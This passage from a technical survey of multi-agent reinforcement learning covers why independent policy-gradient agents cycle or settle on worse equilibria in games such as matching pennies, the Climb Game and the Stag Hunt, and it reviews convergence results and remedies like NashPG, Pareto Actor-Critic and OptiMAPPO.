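Because actual updates have a finite size, the agents spiral outwards towards nearly deterministic policies. In terms of the logits, $1/(p(1-p)) = 2 + e^x + e^{-x}$, so $C$ curves upwards in every direction. Each update follows the tangent to the current loop, which lies outside the loop, so $C$ rises at every step, however small the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, each loop near the even mixture is about 0.4% wider than the last, and doubling the distance from that mixture takes roughly 890,000 updates. At a learning rate of 1, a loop takes about 50 updates and widens by almost half. Unbiased sampling noise, which A2C also has, raises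 $C$ further on average because $C$ curves upwards.

### The latest policy, the average policy and the value

Learning can "converge" in several senses in a game like this, the strongest being that the latest policies approach an equilibrium. In matching pennies they don't, so the final policies depend on when training stops.

The averages of $p$ and $q$ over many loops can still converge to the equilibrium, although the agents may never play it. Each continuous-time loop is symmetric around the even mixture, so each agent picks A half the time on average over a full loop.

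Agents can earn the equilibrium return without playing equilibrium policies. Over a full loop, each agent earns 1/2 on average, which is the value of the game, the return that each agent can guarantee itself. Both agents' current returns can also equal 1/2 away from equilibrium, as they do at $p = 0.75$ and $q = 0.5$. With agent 1's policy at that point, an opponent that always picked B would hold it to 0.25. A return curve that stays flat at the value of the game is therefore no evidence that the policy is safe against a new opponent.

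Much of classical learning theory for games concerns play averaged over time. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) points out that strong guarantees for this average can hold while play itself diverges, cycles or is formally chaotic. Average policies are also awkward to use with neural networks, because averaging two networks' weights doesn't average their action probabilities. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that methods with guarantees only for the average often have to store old agents or train another network to imitate their mixture.

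### Two-player zero-sum games need two learning speeds

*Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) gave the first guarantee that holds after a finite number of episodes for independent policy gradient in two-player zero-sum stochastic games. Each player sees the state, its own actions and the rewards, but not the other player's actions. Both players learn with REINFORCE, without a critic. The games have finitely many states and actions, and every step has some chance of ending the episode.

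The theorem requires one player to learn much more slowly than the other. For a target error of $\epsilon$, the learning rates are of order $\epsilon^{10.5}$ for the slower player and $\epsilon^6$ for the faster one. Ignoring constants, at $\epsilon = 0.1$ the faster player's learning rate is about 30,000 times as large. The faster player stays close to a best response, so the slower player is in effect improving its return against the strongest opponent.

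A version of matching pennies shows how this works. Agent 1 adjusts $p$ directly and agent 2 adjusts $q$, with both values clipped to stay between 0 and 1, and agent 2 learns 100 times as fast. From $p = 0.75$ and $q = 0.5$, $q$ quickly drops to 0 and stays there while $p$ falls towards 1/2. Once $p$ passes 1/2, $q$ rises to 1 before $p$ has moved far. In continuous time, $p$ then stays within 0.05 of 1/2, while $q$ keeps swinging between 0 and 1.

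This guarantee likewise covers only the slower player. A policy picked at random from that player's whole training run has an expected loss against the best opponent within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, but there is no similar guarantee for the player's last policy. To get good policies for both sides, the players can train again with the speeds exchanged, which about doubles the amount of training.

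The players must also agree in advance on who learns slowly. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore don't call their method "strongly independent", a term they reserve for learning in which the players agree on no roles. Identical agents in the splitting game have a similar problem, since they also lack a way to assign roles. When the players learn at equal speeds, gradient methods can cycle at a fixed distance from equilibrium, even in one-step games. Averaging fixes this in one-step games, but the proof relies on a convexity that multi-step policy gradient lacks.

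The theorem doesn't carry over to softmax A2C. If agent 2 learns 100 times as fast in the logit version of matching pennies, a weighted version of $C$ is still constant and the loops are only stretched. Agent 1, starting from 75%, keeps moving between 75% and 25% whatever the ratio of the speeds. In the first version, cutting off the probabilities at 0 and 1 removes the cycle, but softmax policies have no such cutoff.

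### Stable equilibria attract nearby policies

In general-sum games, the agents' rewards can be related in any way. Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria*, asked which equilibria attract policy-gradient agents in any stochastic game with finitely many agents, states and actions. Their guarantees are local, meaning they apply only if learning starts close enough to the equilibrium.

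Let $v(\pi)$ be the vector of all the agents' gradients, each taken with respect to that agent's own action probabilities. An equilibrium $\pi^*$ is stable if

$$\langle v(\pi),\, \pi - \pi^* \rangle < 0$$

for every other joint policy $\pi$ close to it. In other words, the agents' combined update has a component pointing back towards $\pi^*$. The small games used so far give three different results:

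| Equilibrium | Sign of the product nearby | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching game, both always pick A | Negative | Yes |
| Matching game, even mixture | Positive in some directions, negative in others | No |
| Matching pennies, even mixture | Always zero | No |

Giannou and colleagues proved that, with suitable learning rates, agents that start near a stable equilibrium converge to it with probability as close to 1 as desired. The result applies to the agents' latest policies rather than to an average of their policies. Under a somewhat stronger condition on the derivatives of $v$, the squared distance to the equilibrium after $n$ episodes is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, even with REINFORCE estimates. If the equilibrium is strict, meaning that any agent does worse by deviating alone, a small change to the algorithm makes the agents reach it exactly after finitely many episodes.

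Policies reach a strict equilibrium exactly only if training adjusts the action probabilities directly. Near the equilibrium, gradient steps keep pushing these probabilities past the edge of the allowed range, and cutting them off there puts the policy exactly on the edge. A softmax policy only approaches that edge. With REINFORCE, Giannou and colleagues also mix in random actions to limit the noise, as Leonardos and colleagues do, which adds a small bias.

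The theorem describes where learning can end, but it doesn't establish that the agents start close enough to get there. Stability also doesn't imply a good return. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is a strict equilibrium even though both agents would get a higher return if they both cooperated.

### Equilibria that policy gradient avoids

Some games have only equilibria that repel policy gradient. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, found many among linear-quadratic games, a standard model in control theory. The state is a vector $z$ that changes by

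$$z(t+1) = A z(t) + \sum_i B_i u_i(t),$$

where $u_i$ is agent $i$'s action. Each agent pays a cost that is quadratic in the state and its own action, and it learns a matrix $K_i$ for the linear policy $u_i = -K_i z$. With a single agent, policy gradient finds the optimal policy.

With several agents, Mazumdar and colleagues proved that the gradients are all zero only at a Nash equilibrium, provided the starting states vary in every direction, so learning can't stop anywhere else. But the equilibrium can be a saddle point of the learning process, like the even mixture in the matching game, and then agents that start at random positions near it move away with probability 1. In the matching game they reach a better equilibrium, but a linear-quadratic game may have no other equilibrium.

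To see how often this happens, Mazumdar and colleagues generated 1,000 two-agent games with a two-dimensional state for each setting of the costs and dynamics. The equilibrium they found was a saddle in 0% to 25% of the games, depending on the setting. These percentages come from one simple family of games and aren't an estimate for typical tasks, but they show that the counterexamples aren't rare accidents.

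In two of these games, policy-gradient agents that started close to the equilibrium moved away from it and settled into a repeating cycle. Runs from different starting points reached the same cycle. A three-agent game also produced a cycle. Unlike the spiral in matching pennies, these cycles can persist with arbitrarily small steps. Averaging the policies over time, which recovers the equilibrium in matching pennies, did not recover it here, so averaging is not a general remedy.

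The non-convergence result also holds when agents use unbiased gradient estimates and shrinking learning rates. Mazumdar and colleagues argue that actor-critic methods have the same problem because they track the same underlying dynamics. If so, a more accurate critic would not help. The result does not apply to zero-sum linear-quadratic games, because their structure rules out saddles of this kind.

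Chao and Etesami (2026), in *Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games*, found a way to reach such equilibria under a structural condition on the game. Write $f_i(x)$ for agent $i$'s cost, where $x$ contains every agent's parameters. The condition is that for some $\mu > 0$, every agent and every $x$,

$$\|\nabla_i f_i(x)\|^2 \ge 2\mu\,\Big(f_i(x) - \min_{y_i} f_i(y_i, x_{-i})\Big).$$

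If an agent could still lower its cost by acting alone, its gradient must therefore have at least a certain size, so any point where every agent's own gradient is zero is an equilibrium. Linear-quadratic games satisfy the condition when the policies stay bounded and the starting states vary enough.

Since some of those games have saddle equilibria, the condition can't guarantee that plain gradient descent converges. Chao and Etesami change the update so that one randomly chosen agent moves at each step, in a direction that can include a correction based on all the agents' costs and approximate best responses. In a two-agent game whose only equilibrium was a saddle, this method converged from every starting point they tried, while plain gradient descent failed. But the correction uses gradients of the other agents' costs, so the agents no longer learn independently.

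### Limits on every learning rule

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) shows that a large class of independent updates cannot guarantee convergence to Nash equilibrium in all games. A learning process is uncoupled if no player's adjustment depends on the other players' payoff functions. Independent policy gradient is uncoupled. In matching pennies, for example, agent 1's update depends on how agent 2 behaves but not on what agent 2 earns. The method remains uncoupled with a critic that sees everyone's actions, provided the critic still estimates only the agent's own return.

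Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled dynamics of this kind are guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. Convergence can still be guaranteed for narrower classes, such as potential games. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2006), they also showed that procedures combining random experimentation with a memory of the last two rounds can reach a deterministic equilibrium with probability 1, if the game has one. These procedures search for an equilibrium instead of following a gradient.

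In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) later dropped the restriction to uncoupled rules and showed that even rules that use every player's payoffs can fail. The theorem covers deterministic rules without memory, in which the current joint policy fully determines the next one. Their 2022 preprint gives the example of a rock-paper-scissors variant whose equilibria form a closed six-sided path. Under any such continuous rule, some starting points in this game lead to lasting behavior other than equilibrium play. The preprint also extends the result to approximate equilibria. In a range of games with payoffs between 0 and 1, no such rule converges, in the required sense, to policies within about 0.09 of equilibrium.

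According to Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, the exact version has limited scope because it depends on a game with special numerical coincidences and on a demanding definition of convergence. Under a weaker definition, the trivial rule of choosing an equilibrium and moving straight towards it converges in every game, but a single step is as hard to compute as the equilibrium itself. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that any rule that converges in every game must be intractable in this way, unless equilibria are easy to compute after all. They have proved this only for two families of rules.

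The 2023 theorem applies to an idealized form of A2C with exact gradients and no learned critic. Actual A2C samples its actions, and its critic carries information from earlier updates. These differences don't provide the missing guarantee, because in matching pennies the noise in A2C pushes the policies away from the equilibrium rather than helping them find it.

### Regularizing towards a reference policy

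In two-player zero-sum games, a small change to the objective can stop the cycling, and the simplest such change is an entropy bonus. Near the even mixture in matching pennies, the bonus adds a term of about $-\beta x/4$ to the gradient for agent 1's logit and a corresponding term for agent 2's. With exact gradients, a learning rate of 0.01 and $\beta = 0.01$, this outweighs the outward drift, and the distance to equilibrium halves about every 28,000 updates.

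The bonus leads the agents to this equilibrium only because both actions are equally likely there. If agent 1 instead earns 3 when both pick A, 1 when both pick B and 0 otherwise, and agent 2 loses the same amount, then each agent picks A 25% of the time in equilibrium. With $\beta = 0.2$, agent 1 settles at picking A 31.6% of the time and agent 2 at 21.1%.

Multi-round regularization removes this error. It replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\rho_i$, so that each agent maximizes

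$$U_i(\pi) - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \rho_i),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With an even reference policy, this is the entropy bonus plus a constant. Once the agents have settled, their new policies become the references for the next round. In the modified game with $\alpha = 0.2$, the policies approach the equilibrium quickly:

| Round | Agent 1 picks A | Agent 2 picks A |
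|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 31.6% | 21.1% |
| 2 | 24.4% | 23.2% |
| 3 | 24.5% | 25.0% |
| Equilibrium | 25.0% | 25.0% |

Yu and colleagues proved that an idealized version of this procedure converges to an exact equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information, such as poker. Each round brings the policies strictly closer to equilibrium. The proof assumes that the agents solve each round fully and that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every complete plan of play.

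Their practical algorithm, NashPG, runs a fixed number of policy-gradient updates per round and then resets the references. Their implementation differs from IPPO by only about 20 lines of code. NashPG has no convergence guarantee, because it cuts each round short and penalizes changes to the action probabilities at each decision instead of changes to whole plans. The evidence for it comes from Yu and colleagues' experiments on seven games, with five runs each, and it didn't diverge in any of the comparisons. In the four games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, which is how much a best-responding opponent can gain, NashPG matched or beat four earlier methods on that measure.

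In the three larger games, including two-player no-limit poker, they trained opponents to exploit the final policies. This test can miss weaknesses because the trained opponents may not be best responses. In direct matches, NashPG's average payoff was positive against all four methods, but its lead over Magnetic Mirror Descent, which keeps the same reference throughout, was too small to distinguish from noise in two of the three games. Too weak a penalty lets noise disrupt learning, while too strong a penalty slows progress towards equilibrium.

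Holeček and Lisý's NashDreamer combines reference-policy methods with a learned model of the game, so that agents can practice on simulated play. It trains the model on both players' observations and actions, which addresses the confusion between opponent and environment described above. If the model is ideal, NashDreamer has the same guarantee as the policy-gradient method it uses. That guarantee is for a Nash equilibrium with Regularized Nash Dynamics, which resets its reference policy, but only for a regularized equilibrium, like the 31.6% and 21.1% in round 1, with Magnetic Mirror Descent. In five benchmark games, NashDreamer needed less real play early in training than methods without a model.

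A different kind of regularization gives a proof for policy gradient itself. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2025) covers two-player zero-sum games whose objectives can depend on visit frequencies, as in the work of Barakat and colleagues. Ordinary zero-sum stochastic games are a special case. The method penalizes one player's visit frequencies, which makes that player's best response unique and keeps it from jumping when the opponent changes slightly. The players either take turns updating, or one makes many updates for each update of the other. Both schemes reach an $\epsilon$-equilibrium in a number of updates and samples that grows polynomially with $1/\epsilon$ and the size of the game. As in the work of Daskalakis and colleagues, the players need to agree on their roles, and the proof covers policies that store action probabilities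 separately for each state, not neural networks.

All of these regularization results are for two players with exactly opposed interests. Such games can have many equilibria, but they all give the same value, and if each player follows its part of a different equilibrium, the result is still an equilibrium. Yu and colleagues leave general games to future work and note that choosing among equilibria is a further problem there.

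## Why learners settle on a worse outcome when a better one exists

Agents with a common reward can converge to an equilibrium that gives all of them less reward than another equilibrium would. This happens for three reasons. First, while partners still act mostly at random, the expected gradient can point towards the worse outcome. Second, the starting policies can lie in the worse outcome's basin of attraction. Third, even if the expected gradient points towards the better outcome, an unlucky batch of samples can make the estimated gradient point the other way. Collecting more data per update helps only with the third problem.

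### How random partners make the best action look worst

The first problem appears in the Climb Game, where Lyu and colleagues' agents settled for a reward of 5. Both agents receive the reward in the cell for their pair of actions. The last column gives agent 1's average reward if agent 2 chooses its action uniformly at random.

| | Agent 2 picks A | Agent 2 picks B | Agent 2 picks C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
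| Agent 1 picks A | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| Agent 1 picks B | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 |
| Agent 1 picks C | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |

If agent 1 also starts by choosing uniformly, its overall average is −3.4. The advantages of A, B and C are then −2.9, −2.2 and +5.1, so the policy gradient makes only C more likely. Agent 2's averages for A, B and C are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7, which also favor C. A is part of the best joint action, but at this stage an agent that picks A usually earns less than one that picks C.

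This problem is known as relative overgeneralization. Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2019) describe it in the Climb Game in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Both agents drift to C, then agent 1 moves to B, and agent 2 follows. The rewards in the table show why. Once agent 2 almost always picks C, agent 1 gains by switching to B, which earns 6 against C instead of 5, as long as agent 2 picks A less than about 3% of the time. Agent 2 gains by switching to B only when agent 1 picks B more than five times as often as C. Both then settle on B and earn 7, and an agent that tried A alone would earn −30.

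Training may stop at any point along this path, so different experiments end with different rewards. Lyu and colleagues' agents stayed at C. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), MAPPO reached an average of 7 per round. HATRPO, a related method that updates agents one after another, averaged 6. This could mean that agents stopped halfway or that some runs ended at 5 and others at 7.

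A more accurate critic doesn't help, because A is a bad choice against these partners. If agent 2 divides its remaining choices evenly between B and C, agent 1 does best with A only when agent 2 picks A more than 61% of the time. Neither agent benefits from choosing A until the other already chooses it often enough.

### Five ways for coordination to fail

Matignon and colleagues list five problems that can keep independent learners from coordinating. Two of them are incompatible optimal equilibria and an environment that changes as partners learn, both described earlier. The other three concern penalties, exploration and random rewards.

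The trap in the Climb Game is called a shadowed equilibrium. A joint policy shadows an equilibrium if the worst payoff when one agent deviates from the equilibrium is lower than the worst payoff when one agent deviates from that policy. In the Climb Game, an agent that deviates alone from A can earn −30, while an agent that deviates alone from C earns at least 0. C therefore shadows A, the best equilibrium, even though C is not itself an equilibrium.

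Exploration makes such penalties more common. If each of $n$ agents explores with probability $\epsilon$, the probability that at least one does is

$$1 - (1-\epsilon)^n.$$

With five agents that each explore 10% of the time, at least one explores in 41% of rounds. The others may then adapt to an action that was only exploratory. Random rewards add to the problem, because an agent that gets an unusually low reward can't tell whether another agent or the environment caused it.

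Matignon and colleagues tested five variants of Q-learning on small games. The penalty game is their three-action game from the first section, in which agents receive $k$ instead of 10 if one chooses $a$ and the other $c$, and 2 if both choose $b$. In the noisy Climb Game, the reward when both agents choose B is 14 or 0 with equal probability instead of always 7. The table shows the percentage of 500 trials that ended at the best joint action, with exploration tuned for each method. A dash marks a combination they did not test.

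| Method | Penalty game, $k = 0$ | Penalty game, $k = -100$ | Climb Game | Noisy Climb Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 100 | 97 | 16 | – |
| Policy hill climbing | 100 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| Recursive frequency maximum Q-value | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Policy hill climbing is the closest of these methods to A2C, because it stores action probabilities and changes them in small steps. It failed in every trial of the two games with large penalties. The three successful methods are all optimistic, meaning they give low rewards less weight. Distributed Q-learning raises its estimates but never lowers them. This works when rewards are fixed, but in the noisy game a lucky reward of 14 becomes its estimate of B's value. Hysteretic Q-learning lowers its estimates more slowly than it raises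 them. The recursive method also tracks how often each action earns its maximum reward. When every reward in the Climb Game was random, hysteretic Q-learning never found the best joint action, and the recursive method found it in only 58% of trials.

### How large is the better outcome's basin?

In the Stag Hunt, each of two agents chooses either A, which succeeds only if both choose it, or B, which is safer. Each cell lists agent 1's reward, then agent 2's.

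| | Agent 2 picks A | Agent 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 picks A | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Agent 1 picks B | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use this game to explain the effect of random partners. Against a partner that chooses evenly, A earns 2 on average and B earns 2.5, so both agents learn B. But a different starting point could lead them to A. With $p$ and $q$ as the probabilities that the two agents pick A, agent 1's expected return is

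$$3pq + q - 2p + 2,$$

and its slope with respect to $p$ is $3q - 2$. Agent 1 therefore moves towards A when agent 2 picks A more than two-thirds of the time.

If each agent has one logit and follows exact gradients in small steps, about 30% of all starting pairs $(p, q)$ lead to cooperation. If one agent starts at 50%, the other must start above about 79% for the pair to reach cooperation. This share also depends on how the policies are parameterized. If the agents adjust $p$ and $q$ directly, the boundary is the line $p + q = 4/3$ and only 22% of starting pairs lead to cooperation.

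Giannou and colleagues' theorem on local convergence applies once the agents are close enough to a stable equilibrium. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) studies how to get agents into the right basin of attraction. It uses Meta-MAPG, an existing method that adds two corrections to the policy gradient, one for how an agent's policy affects its own later updates and one for how it affects its partners' updates.

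A simple version of the correction for partners shows why it can help. In the Stag Hunt, agent 2's slope is $3p - 2$, so it grows by 3 for each unit that $p$ grows. Agent 1's return grows by $3p + 1$ for each unit that $q$ grows. If agent 2 is about to take one gradient step of size $\eta$, its response adds

$$3\eta(3p + 1)$$

to agent 1's gradient. This term is always positive, so it always pushes agent 1 towards A. At even odds the ordinary gradient is −0.5 and the correction is $7.5\eta$, so a step size above 1/15 is enough to reverse the update.

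Shcherbinin and colleagues started agents from each point of a 21-by-21 grid in a Stag Hunt. Ordinary policy gradient reached cooperation from 27.0% of the starting points and Meta-MAPG from 42.6%. Meta-MAPG succeeded from 72 points where policy gradient failed, mostly along the boundary between the basins of attraction, and failed from none where policy gradient succeeded. The whole gain came from Meta-MAPG's correction for partners' learning. Over 100 seeds, policy gradient succeeded in 27% of runs with or without the correction for an agent's own learning, and in 42% with the correction for partners' learning. Scaling up the ordinary updates to the same size had almost no effect, so larger steps don't explain the gain.

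Shcherbinin and colleagues found a similar pattern in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where ordinary policy gradient succeeded in 8% of runs and Meta-MAPG in 37%. Most runs still failed in both games. In theory, the correction enlarges the preferred equilibrium's basin only if it points towards that equilibrium when the agents are near it. A permanent correction also shifts the point at which learning stops, so they recommend fading it out once the agents have reached the right basin. Fading it out made no measurable difference in the Stag Hunt.

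The results with neural networks were much weaker. Shcherbinin and colleagues added the corrections to IPPO and trained each version with 25 seeds per task. The hardest task was a kitchen from the cooking game Overcooked, in which a counter separates two cooks and neither can make soup alone. The median return was zero for every method. IPPO with the correction for partners had the highest mean return, 4.77 compared with 3.10 for plain IPPO, but nearly all of it came from one run with a return of 117. Plain IPPO succeeded in more runs. The methods did about equally well in three navigation and communication tasks. In a neural version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, every run ended in defection.

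### When anticipating a partner backfires

A similar correction can make coordination worse. *Coordinating Fully-Cooperative Agents Using Hierarchical Learning Anticipation* (Bighashdel, de Geus and colleagues, 2023) studies a matching game in which both agents earn $\alpha$ if they match and $k$ if they don't, with $k$ zero or negative. It compares ordinary gradient steps with two methods in which agents anticipate each other's next step. In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), each agent tries to influence the other's step, while in Look-Ahead it only predicts that step.

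Let $g = \alpha - k$ be the cost of a mismatch, and let $u = p - 1/2$ and $v = q - 1/2$ measure how far each agent leans towards the first action. Ordinary gradients give

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2gv, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = 2gu.$$

The difference $u - v$ shrinks at rate $2g$, so the agents end up matching however large the penalty is. LOLA adds $8\eta g^2 u$ to agent 1's rate and $8\eta g^2 v$ to agent 2's, where $\eta$ is the size of the anticipated step. The difference then changes at the rate $8\eta g^2 - 2g$, which is positive if

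$$g > \frac{1}{4\eta}.$$

Beyond this threshold, some starting points lead to a permanent mismatch. For Look-Ahead, the added terms are half as large, so the threshold is $1/(2\eta)$. Suppose agents receive a reward of 1 for matching and −3 for mismatching, so $g$ is 4. With $\eta = 0.1$, LOLA agents can mismatch forever, but Look-Ahead agents still match because their threshold is 5.

The added term pushes each agent further towards the action it already favours. If one agent favours A and the other favours B, each moves further towards its own choice because it expects the other to follow. In the Stag Hunt, the corresponding term pushes both agents towards A, so this conflict doesn't arise. Anticipation is therefore riskier when the agents must choose between equally good outcomes than when one outcome is best for everyone.

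Bighashdel and colleagues avoid the conflict by ranking the agents. A higher-ranked agent anticipates how those below it will respond, and the lower-ranked agents follow its planned update instead of trying to influence it. The researchers proved that this method prevents mismatching in the two-action game. However, the agents must agree on a ranking during training, so they are no longer fully independent.

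### How unlucky samples can reverse a good gradient

Corrado and Hanna studied failures that occur even when the expected gradient points towards the best outcome. Their main example has these rewards:

| | Agent 2 picks A | Agent 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 picks A | 12, 12 | 0, 6 |
| Agent 1 picks B | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

Against a partner that chooses evenly, A earns 6 on average and B earns 4, so exact gradients would take both agents from even odds to A. But suppose that in four rounds agent 1 picks A, B, A, B while agent 2 picks B, A, B, A. Each agent earns 0 whenever it picks A and 6 whenever it picks B, so both become more likely to pick B. This happens because they never picked the same action in the same round, even though each tried both actions equally often.

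With a baseline of 5, the true gradient on each agent's logit for A is 0.5, but these four rounds give an estimate of −1.5. Such errors are common in small batches. When both agents pick A half the time, agent 1's estimate has the wrong sign in 26% of all possible four-round batches, and both agents' estimates do in 16%. Agent 1's error rate falls to about 7% with 40 rounds and about 1% with 100. The agents can recover from one bad update, because A remains the better choice for each agent as long as its partner picks A more than 25% of the time. Large steps or several bad batches in a row can push the probability of picking A below that threshold.

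Corrado and Hanna use the term "joint sampling error" for the mismatch between how often joint actions appear in the data and how often the agents' current policies would produce them. Correcting each agent's samples separately doesn't remove this error. For example, if each agent always picks the action it has tried less often, two agents can alternate forever between (A, B) and (B, A), never choosing the same action at the same time. Their method, MA-PROPS, collects data with a central policy that makes a joint action more likely if it has appeared less often than expected under the agents' current policies. The agents then use this data to update their separate policies.

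Across 100 seeds of MAPPO training, the method raised success rates by 15 percentage points in a small grid world, 10 in a foraging task, and 19 in BoulderPush, where two agents must push a boulder together. Balancing each agent's samples separately lowered the grid-world success rate by 20 points, gave no improvement in BoulderPush, and helped only slightly in foraging.

Corrado and Hanna changed the rewards in many of these games so that the expected gradient would favor cooperation at the start. For example, they reduced the penalty for pushing the boulder alone from −0.1 to −0.02, and the Climb Game's −30 penalty to −3. This isolates sampling error, but it means the gains don't carry over to the original games, where better sampling would only estimate a misleading gradient more precisely. The central policy also has to choose among all joint actions, whose number grows exponentially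 with the number of agents.

### Where independent learners succeed and fail on benchmarks

Independent learners do well on many standard benchmarks. IPPO beat the published MAPPO results on the three hard StarCraft maps described earlier, and independent A2C learned to make deliveries in the warehouse tasks. In the 2026 tests by Shcherbinin and colleagues, IPPO reached the target return in all 25 runs of a task where three agents spread out over three landmarks. Neither IPPO nor any of the peer-aware variants ever reached the target in a task where one agent had to tell another where to go.

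The results are much worse when failed attempts at cooperation carry a large penalty. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2021 benchmark by Papoudakis and colleagues in which both independent A2C and MAA2C, which gives A2C a critic that uses the full state, failed in the Climb Game and in penalty games with negative $k$. This fits the earlier result that such a critic doesn't change the expected gradient if the agents also see the full state. Corrado and Hanna count MAPPO as independent learning because its critic doesn't take the agents' joint actions as input.

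Christianos and colleagues found the same pattern in larger tasks. MAA2C and MAPPO failed in the Climb Game with two agents and in a version with three. In a foraging task where two agents had to collect food together and lost 0.6 for each failed attempt, both methods earned about zero, although a return of 1 was possible. With three agents, MAPPO earned about 0.6 when some food required only two agents, but the agents failed when the food required all three.

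Most simple games don't have this problem. Christianos and colleagues also tested MAA2C on all 21 distinct two-agent, two-action games in which the agents rank the outcomes without ties and agree on the best one. It failed to find the best outcome reliably in only three, all similar to the Stag Hunt. Fifteen of the 21 have only one equilibrium, so any method that finds an equilibrium solves them.

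The evidence on the penalty game is mixed. With $k = -100$, Christianos and colleagues found that MAA2C and MAPPO reached one of the best equilibria, which pay 10. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, MAPPO earned 10 per round when $k$ was 0 but only 2 for every $k$ from −25 to −100, which means its agents settled on the safe action $b$.

Different entropy bonuses could explain the disagreement. Christianos and colleagues started actor-critic training with a large entropy coefficient and gradually reduced it. With $k = -100$ and a coefficient of 1.5, the game with the bonus has an equilibrium in which each agent picks $b$ about 93% of the time and $a$ and $c$ about 3.4% each. This equilibrium is unstable because if one agent moves one percentage point from $c$ to $a$, the other does best by moving about 2.5 points in the same direction, so the agents can leave $b$ together. With a coefficient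 of 0.01, they almost never pick $a$ or $c$, and $b$ is stable. A method's success on such a game can therefore depend on a setting that has little to do with how it handles other agents.

Seeing each other's choices in time to react can also help agents coordinate. Palmer and colleagues built a longer version of the Climb Game in which two firefighters must choose how to fight a fire and can't reverse their choice. Q-learning agents mostly found better joint policies when they could see each other choose than when they couldn't. This supports Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' suggestion that StarCraft battles are easier because agents can coordinate over a series of steps.

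### Pareto Actor-Critic

If random partners make a good action look bad, one remedy is to judge each action as if the partners would respond well to it. Christianos and colleagues do this in Pareto Actor-Critic. An ordinary actor-critic averages an action's value over what the partners currently do, and Pareto Actor-Critic replaces this average with the best case:

$$\max_{a_{-i}} Q_i(s, a_i, a_{-i}).$$

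In the Stag Hunt, A is then worth 4 and B 3, whatever the partner does. In the Climb Game, A, B and C are worth 11, 7 and 5 to agent 1, so its gradient favors A from the start.

The method assumes a no-conflict game, in which the joint policies that maximize one agent's return also maximize everyone else's. Common-reward games and the Stag Hunt meet this condition. The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't, because each agent does best by defecting while the other cooperates, so two agents that each pursued their own best outcome would both defect.

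The critic must also learn the value of every joint action, and finding the best case requires checking every combination of the partners' actions. With five agents and six actions each, every agent has to compare 1,296 combinations for each of its own actions. Christianos and colleagues tried a version that needs less computation because it builds the team's value from pairs of agents. It solved the two-agent Climb Game but not the three-agent version, where the best reward depends on all three agents at once. The maximum of uncertain estimates can also be too high, so the critic is trained on several steps of observed rewards followed by its own estimate.

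In experiments with five seeds per task, Pareto Actor-Critic was the only one of the nine methods tested that found a best equilibrium in the penalty game and both Climb Games. Its returns were close to the maximum in both foraging tasks. In BoulderPush, its returns were negative for the first half of training because the agents kept trying to cooperate despite the penalties, but it ended with the highest return.

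But the best-case value doesn't help an agent choose between tied actions. In the matching game, both actions have a best-case value of 1, so an accurate critic gives a gradient of zero even when the partner clearly favors A, whereas the ordinary gradient would move the agent towards A. The same problem arises between $a$ and $c$ in the penalty game. Christianos and colleagues report that the agents coordinated there anyway and credit the learned policy, but the update rule alone doesn't explain this coordination. A Q-learning method that also assumed the best case sometimes chose mismatched actions in this game and earned −100.

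### Optimistic updates

Zhao and colleagues make a smaller change. Their method, OptiMAPPO, sets negative advantage estimates to zero before updating the actor:

$$\hat A_t \leftarrow \max(\hat A_t, 0).$$

The agents still learn from good outcomes but no longer learn to avoid actions that turned out badly. This requires only one extra line of code and no critic for joint actions.

If both agents choose uniformly at the first update in the Climb Game and the critic correctly predicts an average reward of −3.4, agent 1's estimated advantage for A is 14.4, −26.6 or 3.4, depending on agent 2's action. Replacing the negative advantage with zero gives A an average of 6.0, compared with 6.6 for B, 5.1 for C and 5.9 overall. A is now slightly above average, so its logit rises slightly instead of falling sharply. As the agents improve, the critic's prediction rises and fewer rewards exceed it. Once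 the prediction reaches 7, only the joint action worth 11 still has a positive advantage.

This works because each sampled reward reflects a particular action by the partner. If the critic estimated each action's average value perfectly and the method clipped those averages, A and B would both get zero, C would keep its advantage of 5.1, and the agents would still move towards C. It also works only if both agents try A at the same time before either has nearly stopped choosing it.

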